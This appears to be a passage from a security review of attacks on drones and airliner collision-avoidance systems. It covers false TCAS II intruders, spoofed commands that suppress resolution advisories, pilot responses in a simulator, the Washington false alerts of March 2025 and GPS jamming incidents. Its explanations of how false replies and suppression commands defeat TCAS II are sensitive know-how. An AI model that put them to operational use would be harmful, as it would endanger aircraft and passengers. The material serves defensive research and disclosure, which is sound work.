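Both camera attacks worked on drones in flight. Each exploits a simple rule in the drone's control software, either to back away from close objects or to keep the tracking box the same size. The attacker did not have to control the drone's exact path because the drone's own reaction moved it, so the attacks tolerated some movement and imprecision. Wind could still weaken them, since a gust can swing the cameras out of a beam or tilt an umbrella away from the drone.

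The attacks on learned policies need more from the attacker over a longer time, and the simulations leave out many of the things that could spoil them. In the studies of drones among moving obstacles, the drone moves exactly as its velocity command says:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t\,\Delta t$$

The simulated drone has no inertia and meets no wind, and the other drones' broadcasts are always accurate. ASGARD's simulator models the drone's motion more fully, but Salehi and Pattabiraman leave tests on real drones for future work. Real drones could also be harder to defend because they cannot turn instantly. They therefore need more clearance than a simulated drone and can tolerate less error from a false position.

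Sensor fusion did not stop the attack with lights, and the simulations cannot show how much it would help against false positions. PX4's check did not catch a slow drift, but a drone with a depth camera could estimate its motion from the images and compare this estimate with the satellite position. The comparison should reveal a drift of a metre per second if the drone is hovering near a building, but the drift would be harder to detect over open ground with few features to track.

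None of these studies flew a drone with a learned policy while falsifying its position data. One reason may be that transmitting false navigation signals outdoors is generally illegal. But researchers could avoid transmitting anything by adding the error to the satellite readings inside the drone's software, and could fly it in a netted area with soft obstacles. This would test the camera, the autopilot's check and the policy working together, and enough flights would provide the missing crash rate.

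## Laboratory and flight-simulator tests of attacks on airliner collision avoidance

Researchers cannot try out false advisories on an airliner with passengers aboard, so they have run collision-avoidance software on recorded flights, sent false signals to certified equipment in a shielded enclosure, and given pilots false advisories in a flight simulator. None of these experiments covers a whole attack, from the false signal to the crew's response. The software runs involved no radio or crew, the enclosure held no moving aircraft, and the false intruders in the flight simulator needed no transmitter.

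### Why TCAS II accepts false traffic

TCAS II cannot check who sent a message, because its messages carry no authentication, such as a digital signature. The standard also requires equipment to accept any message with the correct address. Berges, Shivakumar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Feasibility of Exploiting Traffic Collision Avoidance System Vulnerabilities*, point out that the system therefore treats every reply to its interrogations as coming from a real aircraft. A unit that ignored replies it could not verify might miss a real aircraft nearby, which is worse than a needless alert.

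An attacker can exploit this trust by sending false replies, which can make TCAS II track an aircraft that does not exist and issue an unnecessary RA. The attacker can also send a false command that can stop TCAS II from issuing RAs, even when the crew needs one.

Creating a false intruder is much the harder of the two attacks. The attacker can put any height in the reply but cannot choose the direction, because the false intruder always appears in the direction of the transmitter. This hardly limits the attack, because TCAS II issues only vertical RAs. The main obstacle is distance, which TCAS II measures by timing the reply. To make the false intruder seem closer than the transmitter, the attacker has to reply sooner than a genuine transponder would.

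The early attempts failed to meet this requirement. In one, the replies came so late that the false aircraft would have appeared about 908 kilometres away, according to *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024). Berges and colleagues had no TCAS II equipment, so they tested their false aircraft on emulated receivers. Even their best run lost nearly 60% of the replies. Their paper describes how a false aircraft might make one airliner fly towards another, but they never tried this on a real unit.

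### False intruders on recorded flights

An attacker may not need to reply early. In *Understanding realistic attacks on airborne collision avoidance systems* (2022, first circulated in 2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues assumed an attacker who stands still on the ground and replies at the normal time. The false intruder then always appears as far from the target aircraft as the attacker is, and it seems to approach only while the aircraft flies towards the attacker.

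From the ACAS X standard, Smith and colleagues calculated which aircraft such an attacker could affect. ACAS X interrogates another aircraft directly only once it is close or closing fast. In the case least favourable to the attacker, the distance has to be 3.1 nautical miles or less. This is the straight-line distance $r$, which depends on the ownship's height $s$ above the attacker and the horizontal distance $h$ between them:

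$$r^2 = h^2 + s^2$$

An aircraft that passes overhead at almost 3.1 nautical miles is within reach only for a moment, and an advisory needs a series of replies. The team therefore looked for aircraft that come within reach while $h$ is at least as large as $s$. That gives

$$s \le \frac{r}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 13{,}300 \text{ feet}$$

For the lower end of the range they used 2,350 feet, which they describe as the nominal minimum height for collision avoidance.

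They then tested the prediction on 6,000 recorded flights, 1,000 from each of six large airports in Europe and the United States. They ran the reference code from the ACAS X standard on each flight, gave it the false intruder's distance, direction and height once a second, and had the ownship obey any advisory immediately. For each flight, a search program tried two attacker positions and different height profiles for the false intruder, and kept the attack with the most serious effect. They counted an attack as successful if it produced an RA for at least one second.

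| Flight phase | Success, all flights | Success, flights entirely between 2,350 and 13,306 feet | Median largest change in height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descending | 67.8% of 2,763 | 85.9% of 1,571 | 579 feet |
| Level | 20.1% of 2,103 | 60.3% of 658 | 584 feet |
| Climbing | 30.4% of 1,134 | 84.6% of 227 | 901 feet |
| All | 44.0% of 6,000 | 78.9% of 2,456 | about 590 feet (average) |

An aircraft's height had the most effect on whether an attack succeeded. Only about 6% of flights that never entered the predicted height range got an RA. Within that range, climbing aircraft were almost as vulnerable as descending ones. Smith and colleagues single out descending aircraft as the most vulnerable, partly because they fly towards an attacker on the ground, but the overall rates differ mainly because most descending flights stayed in the range throughout, while only a fifth of climbing flights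 did. Height also explains much of the difference between airports, where the success rate ranged from 18.7% to 63.0%. The airport with the lowest rate had the fewest flights in the range.

(The paper's counts do not quite agree. The descending flights listed for the six airports add up to 3,121, not 2,763. With the larger number, the success rate for descending flights would be about 60%, still the highest of the three.)

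The team tested the attacker in two positions, directly below the middle and the end of the recorded flight path. The best attack used the middle position in 54% of the successful cases and the end position in 46%, so neither had a clear advantage. In both positions, the ownship flies towards the attacker and passes overhead or nearly so. For a smaller test around Frankfurt, the team placed the attacker at 36 points on a grid and replayed 100 flights. Some areas were clearly better for the attacker than others. Smith and colleagues suggest using maps of these differences to decide where to install radio monitors, since an attacker could operate from anywhere in an area of about 3,000 square kilometres and monitoring all of it would be very expensive.

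The 44% comes from a search program that knew each flight path in advance and reported only the best attack it found, so it does not measure the chance that an attack on a random flight would succeed. A real attacker has to choose a position beforehand and gets one attempt. The simulation also assumes that every false reply arrives, although real radio channels near airports are crowded and lose many messages. However, the simulated attacker could not reply early, and an attacker able to do so would affect more flights.

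Low approaches remain untested because the team discarded data below 3,750 feet, where the recorded heights were unreliable. The study therefore leaves out the part of the flight when an airliner has the least room to manoeuvre, although ACAS Xa issues resolution advisories well below even the 2,350 feet that Smith and colleagues took as the minimum.

### How far the aircraft moved

The longest false resolution advisory (RA) in each flight lasted a median of 25 seconds. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found a similar average of 33 seconds for RAs in service, so a crew could not recognise a false RA by its length.

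In 85% of the successful attacks, the RA at some point required a climb or a descent. In the others, it only required the aircraft to level off or limit its vertical speed. Most aircraft ended up below their original path. The large median for climbing aircraft can exaggerate the danger, because it is measured against where the aircraft would have been if it had kept climbing. An aircraft that levels off for 25 seconds ends up hundreds of feet below its planned path without descending.

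An aircraft in level flight that changes height may be more of a problem. Near busy airports, waiting aircraft circle in stacks, 1,000 feet apart vertically. If one moves 584 feet towards its neighbour, 416 feet remain. That is still four times the vertical distance in the definition of an NMAC, but the neighbour may get a genuine RA and move towards the next aircraft. Smith and colleagues warn of such a chain, but their simulator contained only one real aircraft at a time, so they could not count further RAs or NMACs. When the neighbours also have collision avoidance, their units coordinate with the ownship's, and the attacker cannot control what they do next.

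### Tests on certified equipment

Longo and colleagues carried out a radio attack on real equipment, which the simulation had not done. They connected a certified TCAS II unit to a cockpit display and to a device that supplied the data it would receive in flight. They put the unit's antennas in a shielded enclosure so that no signal could escape. Most of their work went into writing software that could reply in time, which they did not release.

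The TCAS II unit tracked the false aircraft, showed it on the display and announced traffic advisories and resolution advisories (RAs). The team could also choose which manoeuvre the RAs instructed. In one test, the team made the false aircraft appear to have its own TCAS II and coordinate with the unit, and the crew's display showed an instruction to climb.

In 25 repetitions, a false intruder approached from 12 nautical miles at 100 knots. Its displayed distance typically differed from the intended distance by about 125 metres. Traffic advisories began at about 1,500 metres and resolution advisories (RAs) at about 800 metres. An airliner and a real intruder usually close much faster than 100 knots, and Longo and colleagues report no tests of a faster approach. In a further 200 repetitions, the false aircraft appeared suddenly at very short range and stayed there. A traffic advisory followed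 within 10 seconds and an RA within 20 seconds.

Longo and colleagues calculated the paper's best-known figure, a range of 4.2 kilometres, from how quickly their equipment replied. They did not test the attack over that distance. Within that range, an attacker could make the false intruder seem to come all the way to the ownship, but from further away it could seem to come only part of the way. Faster equipment would extend the range, up to a physical limit of about 19 kilometres.

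They also estimate an 80% chance of causing an RA, because an airliner cruising at 950 kilometres per hour takes 16 seconds to cover 4.2 kilometres, and about 80% of the RAs in the laboratory appeared within that time. But airliners usually cruise at 9 kilometres or higher, out of reach of a transmitter on the ground, so the estimate assumes a speed that aircraft within range would not usually fly at. Lower aircraft fly more slowly and stay within range longer. One that passes overhead at 3 kilometres (about 10,000 feet) and 250 knots is within 4.2 kilometres for about 45 seconds, more than twice as long as the slowest RA took to appear. This agrees with the simulations, which also put the risk near airports rather than at cruising height.

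The experiment did not test whether the attack would work outdoors. Nothing else was transmitting in the enclosure, whereas a real attacker would have to pick out one aircraft's interrogations among those of many aircraft and ground radars. The signal would have to be strong enough to reach a distant aircraft, which would make it easier for the authorities to locate. The attacker would also need to know the target aircraft's precise position and height as it moves. A well-funded group might solve these problems, and Longo and colleagues think that military forces probably have suitable tools already. The experiment shows that certified equipment does not reject a well-made false intruder, but it does not show how many groups could produce one in the field.

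### Suppressing advisories by command

The second attack needs far less skill. Ground stations can command TCAS II by radio to stop issuing RAs, a feature meant for places such as parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together on purpose and would otherwise get needless alerts. TCAS II cannot verify that the command comes from a genuine ground station. In the laboratory, every false command worked immediately, and the unit continued to issue traffic advisories but no RAs.

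The cockpit display showed the mode change, so an attentive crew could notice it. The restriction also lapses after a few minutes unless the attacker repeats the command. But repeating it takes few messages, and Longo and colleagues believe one attacker could suppress RAs on many aircraft at once.

The danger to any single flight is small, because few flights need an RA. Some pilots told Smith and colleagues that they see one RA a year at most. At one RA a year, a pilot who flies 700 hours annually has about a 1 in 4,200 chance of an RA in any given ten minutes. Many RAs also occur in encounters that would have ended safely without one. The chance is higher near busy airports, and the total risk grows if an attacker suppresses RAs on many aircraft for hours.

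### The US security notice of January 2025

Longo and colleagues reported both flaws to manufacturers and authorities. The manufacturers that replied accepted the findings but saw no reason to change their products, because the flaws are in the standard and affect any unit that complies with it. Airbus already knew about the suppression attack.

On 21 January 2025, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published the notice *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, which covers both. The notice applies to every version of TCAS II up to the current 7.1.

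| | False intruders | Suppressed RAs |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (out of 10) | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Difficulty of the attack, as scored | high | low |
| Remedy | none available | ACAS X, or a transponder that meets a newer standard |

After consulting the FAA and the researchers, CISA judged the flaws "unlikely to be exploited outside of a lab setting". That judgement is reasonable for false intruders, given the obstacles outdoors, but less convincing for suppression. CISA's notice describes both attacks as highly complex, but CISA scored the complexity of suppression as low, and Longo and colleagues write that someone with limited expertise could carry it out.

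Airlines also have to fix suppression one aircraft at a time, by replacing transponders or installing ACAS X. ACAS X does not solve the problem of false intruders. When Smith and colleagues ran theirs on ACAS X code, it issued resolution advisories (RAs) against them.

CISA does not appear to have revised its assessment. In April 2026, a vulnerability database's copy of the machine-readable notice still listed only CISA's initial publication (with the year misprinted as 2024). INCIBE's *CVE-2024-11166* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's record of the suppression flaw, has a modification date of April 2026 but the same description. The notice, including its statement that CISA knew of no public exploitation, therefore predates the false alerts that crews near Washington received in March 2025.

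That statement was not strong evidence that no attack had occurred. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity*, a September 2026 audit for the US Congress, found that the FAA had no defined way to detect all spoofing and jamming threats in real time. AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* reports that the agency can investigate only after someone reports an incident. A crew that gets a false RA also has little reason to suspect an attack. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) notes that FAA guidance already warns of false RAs from tracking faults, including cases in which an aircraft briefly tracks itself as a threat.

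To detect false intruders, Longo and colleagues favour two checks that airlines could add to one aircraft at a time. The first compares the reported height with the vertical angle at which the signal arrives, so a transmitter on the ground could no longer pass for an aircraft above the receiving aircraft. The second tests whether the signal's frequency has shifted as much as real motion at the apparent closing speed would cause. They have not tested either check on TCAS II. Authenticated messages would offer stronger protection in principle, but aircraft would have to keep accepting unauthenticated replies until every other aircraft had new equipment, and in the meantime an attacker could pose as an aircraft without it.

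### How 30 pilots responded to repeated false advisories

A false RA changes an airliner's path only if someone acts on it. In *A View from the Cockpit* (2020; earlier version *Safety vs. Security*, 2019), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues recruited 30 pilots with a current or recent Airbus A320 qualification. Each flew a 30-minute simulated flight at up to 12,000 feet while the team tried to trigger ten alerts with aircraft the pilot could not see. The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks, but not which systems the team would attack or when.

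All but one of the pilots followed the RAs for as long as they left the system in its normal mode. After the Ueberlingen collision, regulators made it compulsory to follow an RA unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This rule keeps crews from hesitating over a genuine RA, but it also leads them to follow false ones.

Most of the pilots eventually decided that the intruders were not real, because the intruders behaved oddly, the resolution advisories (RAs) came far too often, and air traffic control could not see the traffic. Pilots who switched the system to a lower setting did so after 4.5 RAs on average. Some then switched it to standby after about three more traffic advisories.

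| Setting at the end of the flight | Pilots | What TCAS II still provides |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | traffic advisories and RAs |
| Traffic advisories only | 15 | warnings about traffic, but no manoeuvre |
| Standby | 11 | neither |

Of the 30, 26 turned off RAs, and 11 of those also turned off warnings. According to Berges and colleagues, the transponder still replies to interrogations in either setting, so another aircraft's TCAS II may still detect the airliner and direct its own crew away. But the airliner's crew no longer gets an instruction, and the two aircraft no longer coordinate their manoeuvres.

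Turning the system down has almost the same result as the suppression attack, and the newer transponder does not prevent it. The effect may last longer, because a false command lapses after a few minutes, while the crew's setting stays until they change it. Of the 26 pilots who turned the system down, 22 said they would not trust it again later in the flight.

Three of the four pilots who kept the normal setting also thought the alerts were false, but they considered it too risky to lose the RAs and continued to climb and descend as instructed. Neither choice is clearly wrong. Several pilots said there is no checklist for false TCAS II alerts, which helps explain why their responses varied. Six pilots made extra manoeuvres of their own, such as climbing above their planned height to escape the false traffic, and some turned back to the departure airport (two according to the paper's table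 of results, four according to its discussion). An extra manoeuvre by a pilot who no longer has RAs could lead to a conflict with real traffic.

The same pilots were quicker to dismiss a false terrain warning. Ten landed on the first approach despite the alarm, seven of them because they recognised it as false, and several said that good weather helped. A pilot who can see flat ground and a runway can tell that a terrain warning is false, but not seeing another aircraft is only weak evidence that an RA is false, because aircraft are small, fast and easy to miss. This probably explains why the pilots obeyed several RAs before they acted on their doubts.

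Smith and colleagues report that 28 of the 30 pilots felt the false RAs had made the flight less safe. They worried about other aircraft nearby, distraction, and injuries to passengers and cabin crew who were not strapped in. One compared the effect to "crying wolf". Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, reports that the head of an international pilots' federation has the same worry about false terrain warnings on real flights.

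The figure of 4.5 RAs depends heavily on the set-up. Each pilot flew alone, on a desktop simulator with general-purpose controls and a model of the larger A330, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by this. A pilot with no colleague to share the work may switch off a distracting system sooner, and a pilot who expects a cyberattack may become suspicious sooner. A real crew might therefore obey more false RAs before it stopped obeying them. All 30 pilots said they would have done the same in a real aircraft, but their answers may have been influenced by speaking to the experimenter who had run the test.

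The attacker in this study is also much stronger than the one in the equipment tests. Ten alerts in half an hour would require transmitters along most of the route, because an airliner leaves the range of a single ground transmitter in about a minute. One or two false RAs are far more plausible, and the most relevant result for that case is that nearly all the pilots obeyed.

Training might shorten the period of confusion, and 28 of the 30 pilots thought that simulator training for cyberattacks would be valuable. But some warned that practising with false alerts could teach crews to distrust the system, and a crew that ignores a genuine RA because it suspects an attack is in more danger than one that obeys a false RA.

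### When the autopilot flies the advisory

On some airliners, the autopilot can fly a resolution advisory itself. This removes the delay before a pilot responds and the risk that a startled pilot climbs when told to descend. Longo and colleagues warn that it would also let an attacker change the aircraft's path without the pilot making any decision.

An autopilot would probably respond to the first false RA much as a crew would, only a few seconds earlier, because nearly all the pilots in the simulator obeyed it. Smith and colleagues' simulations of recorded flights, in which the aircraft obeys immediately, model an autopilot better than they model a crew.

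The difference grows if the false RAs continue. Pilots became suspicious because the traffic behaved oddly and there were so many alerts, but the autopilot takes no account of either. It would fly the tenth false RA as promptly as the first unless the crew disconnected it or reduced the TCAS II setting. Crews might wait longer to reduce the setting, because the pilots in the simulator gave the extra work of responding as a main reason for doing so, and the autopilot takes over much of that work. The aircraft would then make more needless climbs and descents but keep its protection against real intruders for longer. Repeating the simulator study with a full crew of two and the autopilot flying the RAs could test this.

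## Incidents in which false or lost signals affected aircraft in flight

On 1 March 2025, several airline crews approaching Washington National Airport received TCAS II instructions to descend because of an aircraft that nobody could find. The laboratory tests had not shown whether certified equipment would accept a false intruder in real traffic. The Washington alerts suggest that it will, but there is no good evidence that whoever sent the signals meant to affect airliners. Interference with satellite navigation is far more common, and it too is often a side effect of military activity.

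### The morning of 1 March 2025

The alerts began shortly after 6 a.m. and continued for three hours. *Unknown Target*, published by Longo, Ratto and colleagues in February 2026, reconstructs the events from recordings of the pilots' radio calls and data the aircraft broadcast automatically. Giacomo Longo, the first author, had also led the laboratory tests on certified equipment.

The team identified ten aircraft. Eight crews reported resolution advisories (RAs), and two reported only traffic advisories. Three of the eight abandoned their landings immediately after the RA and made another attempt.

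Crews reported being at about 1,200 feet when they received a TCAS II instruction to descend. An airliner at that height is already descending towards the runway, so following the instruction means descending faster close to the ground. Smith and colleagues' simulations did not cover this part of the flight. TCAS II showed the intruder above the airliners and slightly left of the nose, at a median distance of 0.2 nautical miles (370 metres). Controllers saw no intruder on radar, and the pilots saw none either, even though at least two flights were making visual approaches, which the airport allows only when visibility is three miles or more.

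Counts of the alerts differ. A letter from House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) to the secretaries of transportation and homeland security lists ten RAs and three abandoned landings. Their count includes Coast Guard aircraft and covers the whole first week of March, and *Who Attacked Flights Near the White House?* (Wise, 2025) reports a second batch of alerts five days after the first. One aircraft can also get more than one RA. *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* (Shepardson, 2025) reports a dozen or more affected flights, which may include flights with only traffic advisories. The list of ten flights may also be one short, because Longo and colleagues quote a radio call about traffic advisories from a flight that is not on it.

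All of these counts are abnormally high for one morning. The same area normally has fewer than three RAs in a month, according to *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, an analysis by Hoag and Sirigu for Aireon, which collects aircraft broadcasts by satellite.

Most crews soon realised that there was no real traffic and landed normally. Longo told Wise that one crew ignored its RA. He considered this the most serious consequence because pilots who get used to false RAs may ignore a genuine one. The pilots in Smith and colleagues' flight simulator similarly lost trust, but they had to work out alone that the traffic was false. At Washington, the tower discussed earlier alerts with later arrivals, so those crews could become suspicious sooner.

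### Evidence for a transmitter on the ground

While an RA is in force, the aircraft broadcasts a message about it. If the intruder has an older transponder that reports height but no unique address, the message also contains the intruder's height, distance and rough direction. Longo and colleagues collected 110 such messages from the eight aircraft. Of these, 106 gave the intruder's height as 2,300 feet. The other four gave 2,500 feet and all came from one aircraft, so they were probably transmission errors.

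An aircraft repeats the message several times during an RA, so these are closer to eight observations than to 110. But it is hard to see how eight aircraft could agree on the same height by chance over three hours. (Transponders report height for a standard air pressure. At that morning's pressure, 2,300 feet meant about 1,950 feet above sea level, which fits one crew's report of traffic 600 feet above them.)

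An equipment fault is very unlikely because the aircraft, built by two manufacturers between 2004 and 2021, all behaved the same way. Hoag and Sirigu also ruled out a known error in which an aircraft tracks itself as a threat, because the intruder stayed at 2,300 feet whatever the airliner's altitude. They did not settle on a cause. Their data are consistent with a real aircraft or a ground transmitter "used for testing or spoofing".

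Longo and colleagues tried to decide between the two by drawing a circle around each airliner, with the reported distance to the intruder as its radius. If the intruder had stayed in one place and the reported distances were correct, the circles would all meet there. They don't, so either the intruder moved along with the airliners or the distances were false.

A real aircraft would have had to accompany one airliner after another down the river, always at the same height and within a mile, without any pilot or controller noticing it. A drone would be harder to see, but it would have to keep up with traffic flying at about 80 metres per second (155 knots) and have a transponder, which drones rarely carry. A stationary transmitter that falsifies its distance is a much more plausible explanation for the observations. The team built such a device and tested it in a shielded enclosure, where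 it made an aircraft appear about 1.9 kilometres closer than the device itself. The enclosure contained no TCAS II unit, and the test shows only that such a transmitter is feasible.

The argument for a false signal is strong. A fixed height also suggests equipment that sends well-formed replies, because random noise would not produce the same number repeatedly. The equipment could have been a test device left running, a decoy or an attacker's transmitter.

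### Locating a transmitter from the aircraft's alerts

When a crew reports a false RA, the controller cannot tell whether a fault or a transmitter caused it. The FAA eventually found the source at Washington by analysing the radio spectrum, which requires special equipment and trained staff. Longo and colleagues propose a faster method that uses only what aircraft already broadcast, namely their own positions and the distance and direction of the false intruder.

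The bearing points towards the transmitter even when the distance is false, but it can be wrong by up to 27 degrees. A single bearing is therefore of little use for locating the transmitter, but bearings from aircraft in different places narrow the area where it could be.

The calculation starts with 1,000 guesses about the transmitter's position, scattered over the area that fits the first message. Every guess $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and each further message changes it:

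$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \cdot L_\theta \cdot L_\rho$$

Here $L_\theta$ measures how well the guess fits the reported direction. If $\delta$ is the angle between the reported direction and the direction from the aircraft to the guess, then

$$L_\theta = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\delta| \le 6^\circ \\ e^{-\frac{1}{2}(\delta/9^\circ)^2} & \text{if } 6^\circ < |\delta| \le 27^\circ \\ \text{almost } 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

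The other factor, $L_\rho$, allows for a false distance. It is 1 if the guess lies between the reported distance and that distance plus the largest amount the transmitter could have subtracted, and almost zero otherwise.

Suppose an airliner flying due south reports an intruder at eleven o'clock, a compass direction of 150 degrees. A guessed position at 154 degrees keeps its full weight. One at 165 degrees, 15 degrees off, keeps a quarter of its weight, or about 6% after a second identical report. One at 190 degrees drops out almost at once. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, the program replaces the poor ones with slightly shifted copies of the good ones. The result is a map of probable positions, which takes a few seconds to compute.

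In simulations, the median error was 855 metres for the kind of transmitter that best fits the Washington data. For transmitters that can falsify distance less, it was 332 metres, and for those that can falsify it more, 1,205 metres. The method assumes that

- the transmitter does not move,
- all the false alerts come from one place and one sender, and
- everything else, including the aircraft's navigation and TCAS II units, works normally.

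Users can partly check the first assumption. When Longo and colleagues simulated moving transmitters, the median estimated area grew from 5 to 155 square kilometres, so a very large area suggests that the assumptions are wrong.

The accuracy at Washington may have been worse than 855 metres. In the simulations, one bearing in ten was entirely random, which the paper describes as conservative, although about a third of the real bearings were outliers. The program discards outliers first, but with so many it may also discard good bearings. The simulated aircraft also flew in random directions from random positions, whereas the real ones followed each other along the river. Bearings taken from similar places cross at shallow angles and fix a position poorly.

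Longo and colleagues write that two encounters, 40 minutes into the incident, would have narrowed the search to 4.3 square kilometres. That area has only a 33% chance of containing the transmitter, even if every assumption holds. If the errors follow a bell curve, an area with a 95% chance would cover about 32 square kilometres. That is still a useful start for a search team, and more encounters would shrink it.

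An attacker could avoid the method by imitating a newer transponder, as in the earlier laboratory tests. The aircraft's RA message would then contain only the intruder's identifier, not its distance or direction. Longo and colleagues suggest adding a broadcast message that includes both, for traffic advisories as well as RAs. Until then, controllers could ask crews to read out the intruder's position from their displays.

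### Who sent the signals, and why

In the team's analysis, the transmitter's most likely position is about 890 metres from the centre of a small block of restricted airspace around the Naval Observatory, where the US vice president lives. The paper gives this airspace a likelihood of 94.1%, which means that positions in it are, on average, 94.1% as likely as those around the best estimate, not that there is a 94.1% chance the transmitter was there.

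On 27 March 2025, Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone technology in the same frequency band as the alerting system. Shepardson reports that the acting head of the FAA confirmed this, and that Cruz said the FAA had warned both agencies against using the band.

According to an FAA briefing cited in a 14 April letter from House Transportation Committee Democrats, the agency's spectrum analysis traced the false alerts to Secret Service counter-drone equipment at a nearby Defense Department site. The FAA had approved the equipment for certain frequencies, with filters to protect neighbouring bands, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits and had not told the FAA that it was switching the equipment on.

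In a statement printed in FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025), the Secret Service denied part of this, saying that it "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the capital region that day. The denial would still be true if the agency had been using the equipment operationally rather than testing it, and the letter includes the question of whether the activation was a test or a response to a possible drone. A Navy official told Wise that the Navy was not involved. An unnamed government source told him that the Secret Service had been testing equipment at the Naval Observatory without informing anyone, and the agency then said it was reviewing the event to "ensure our systems do not interfere" with air traffic.

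These accounts agree on the source but not on how it worked. Cruz described interference from a shared frequency band, which would explain lost or garbled replies better than it would explain a steady false aircraft at 2,300 feet. Longo and colleagues suggest that a counter-drone system might deliberately simulate traffic to keep aircraft out of a protected area. Ryan Gerdes, a co-author of Berges and colleagues' study, objected in Wise's article that drones don't carry TCAS, so a false intruder wouldn't stop them.

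Wise puts the Naval Observatory nearly two miles from the airliners. To make an intruder appear 370 metres away, a transmitter there would have had to shorten the apparent distance by roughly 2.7 kilometres, well beyond the 1.9 kilometres that the laboratory device achieved. The site remains possible because Wise's figure is approximate and better equipment may exist, but nobody has publicly matched the signals to a particular piece of equipment.

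The evidence Longo and colleagues present supports a false signal from the ground but not hostile intent, although their abstract claims compelling evidence of an in-flight cyberattack. Later in the paper, they concede that "detection alone does not constitute attribution". They mention that a foreign state could place a transmitter near a government site to cast suspicion on the government, but only as an illustration, without evidence. The FAA's account, in which one system was switched on outside its agreed limits, explains the alerts without a foreign transmitter. Cruz also said that the agencies had caused the alerts "inadvertently", according to Fortune (2025).

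The most likely explanation is that a US government system caused the alerts, probably without anyone intending to affect airliners. Official evidence for this is still limited. When Longo and colleagues wrote their paper, neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, had published an explanation. The Department of Homeland Security told Congress of an internal investigation, and the FAA told Wise only that it had found and corrected the source. The letter to the two secretaries therefore appears to be the fullest official account, and its description of a briefing is secondhand.

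The lack of hostile intent only partly reduces concern about the risk. In January 2025, CISA judged that false intruders were unlikely outside a laboratory. Five weeks later, a transmitter apparently produced one that TCAS II accepted on several airliners during a normal morning's approaches. Most attackers have less access to equipment and protected sites than a government agency does, but TCAS II did not reject the signals.

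### Counts of satellite-navigation interference

Publicly recorded cases of false intruders are rare, but jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation are routine in some regions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, counted 36,253 cases of interference from January 2023 to September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. Of these, 25,756 were jamming, which had risen by 58%, and 10,497 were spoofing, which had risen by 375%. The Middle East and Europe had the most cases.

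A separate industry workgroup on GPS spoofing estimated that about 41,000 flights encountered spoofing from mid-July to mid-August 2024, about 80 times the monthly average of 500 cases implied by ICAO's total. The ICAO figure appears to count individual reports, while the workgroup estimated how many flights were exposed, whether or not anyone reported it. Spoofing was also increasing quickly, so a summer month in 2024 should be well above the average since 2023. Which count is more suitable for estimating risk depends on whether the risk comes from exposure or from effects serious enough for a crew to report. Both counts are two years old.

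Most of this interference probably targets drones and missiles, not airliners. Wise traces its spread from the war in Syria to Ukraine and the Baltic, and reports that some spoofing in the Baltic seems to have targeted particular aircraft for unknown reasons. A count of affected flights cannot show which aircraft were targeted.

ICAO warns that interference can degrade precise approaches, terrain warnings, the position broadcasts that other aircraft and controllers receive, and the clocks that keep ground systems synchronised. TCAS II is less exposed because its resolution advisories do not depend on satellite-derived positions. Terrain warnings depend directly on the aircraft's position, so a false position may trigger false warnings or prevent real ones. OPSGROUP, a network of pilots and flight operators, lists the loss of terrain warnings among the major effects of interference.

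In the United States, much of the interference comes from military tests. Responsible Statecraft's *US Military testing sowing chaos in civilian skies* cites internal FAA records of 233 incidents in the Southwest during 2017 and the first months of 2018. Some aircraft drifted off course or entered restricted airspace, and pilots declared an emergency in five cases.

### The New Mexico crash of May 2026

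Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, a small medical aircraft flying from Roswell to an airport near Ruidoso, New Mexico, struck a mountain. Both pilots and both flight nurses died. The military was jamming GPS from White Sands Missile Range at the time.

WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary report, released on 17 June. The crew and three other aircraft in the area lost GPS because of the jamming. A controller gave the crew headings towards an approach that uses ground-based radio signals and got the military to stop jamming. The pilots then said they could see the airport and would land visually, so the controller allowed the jamming to resume. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, gives the time of that clearance as 12:10 a.m. An August letter from Rep. Vasquez's office (2026) gives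 the time of the crash as 12:15. The aircraft descended to 9,400 feet, climbed several hundred feet, and hit a mountain at 9,950 feet.

Investigators have established that jamming disrupted the aircraft's GPS, but not that it caused the crash. WTOP News reports that they will name a cause only in the final report, due in 2027. Some accounts go further. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) describes this as the first report in which the NTSB "has held GPS jamming as a factor". Responsible Statecraft writes that the aircraft became disoriented while trying to land with older navigation methods, but the NTSB says the crew had already switched to a visual approach.

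John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told the Associated Press that losing GPS should not lead to losing an aircraft. He asked why a crew that could see the runway would fly into a mountain. One possible answer is that at midnight, pilots can see a lit runway from far away without seeing the dark ground in between. The jamming might still have contributed. It took away the precise satellite approach that usually guides crews around the mountains. According to Rep. Vasquez's office, it also forced the pilot to handle a rapid series of radio messages while flying. It might also have disabled a terrain warning in the last minutes, though whether the aircraft had a working terrain-warning system is a matter for the final report.

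The FAA had warned that GPS might be unreliable within 240 nautical miles of the test site, an area about twice the size of New Mexico, but the warning did not prevent the problem. Pilots receive many such notices and often fly through the areas without losing GPS, so they can infer little about a particular flight from a warning this broad.

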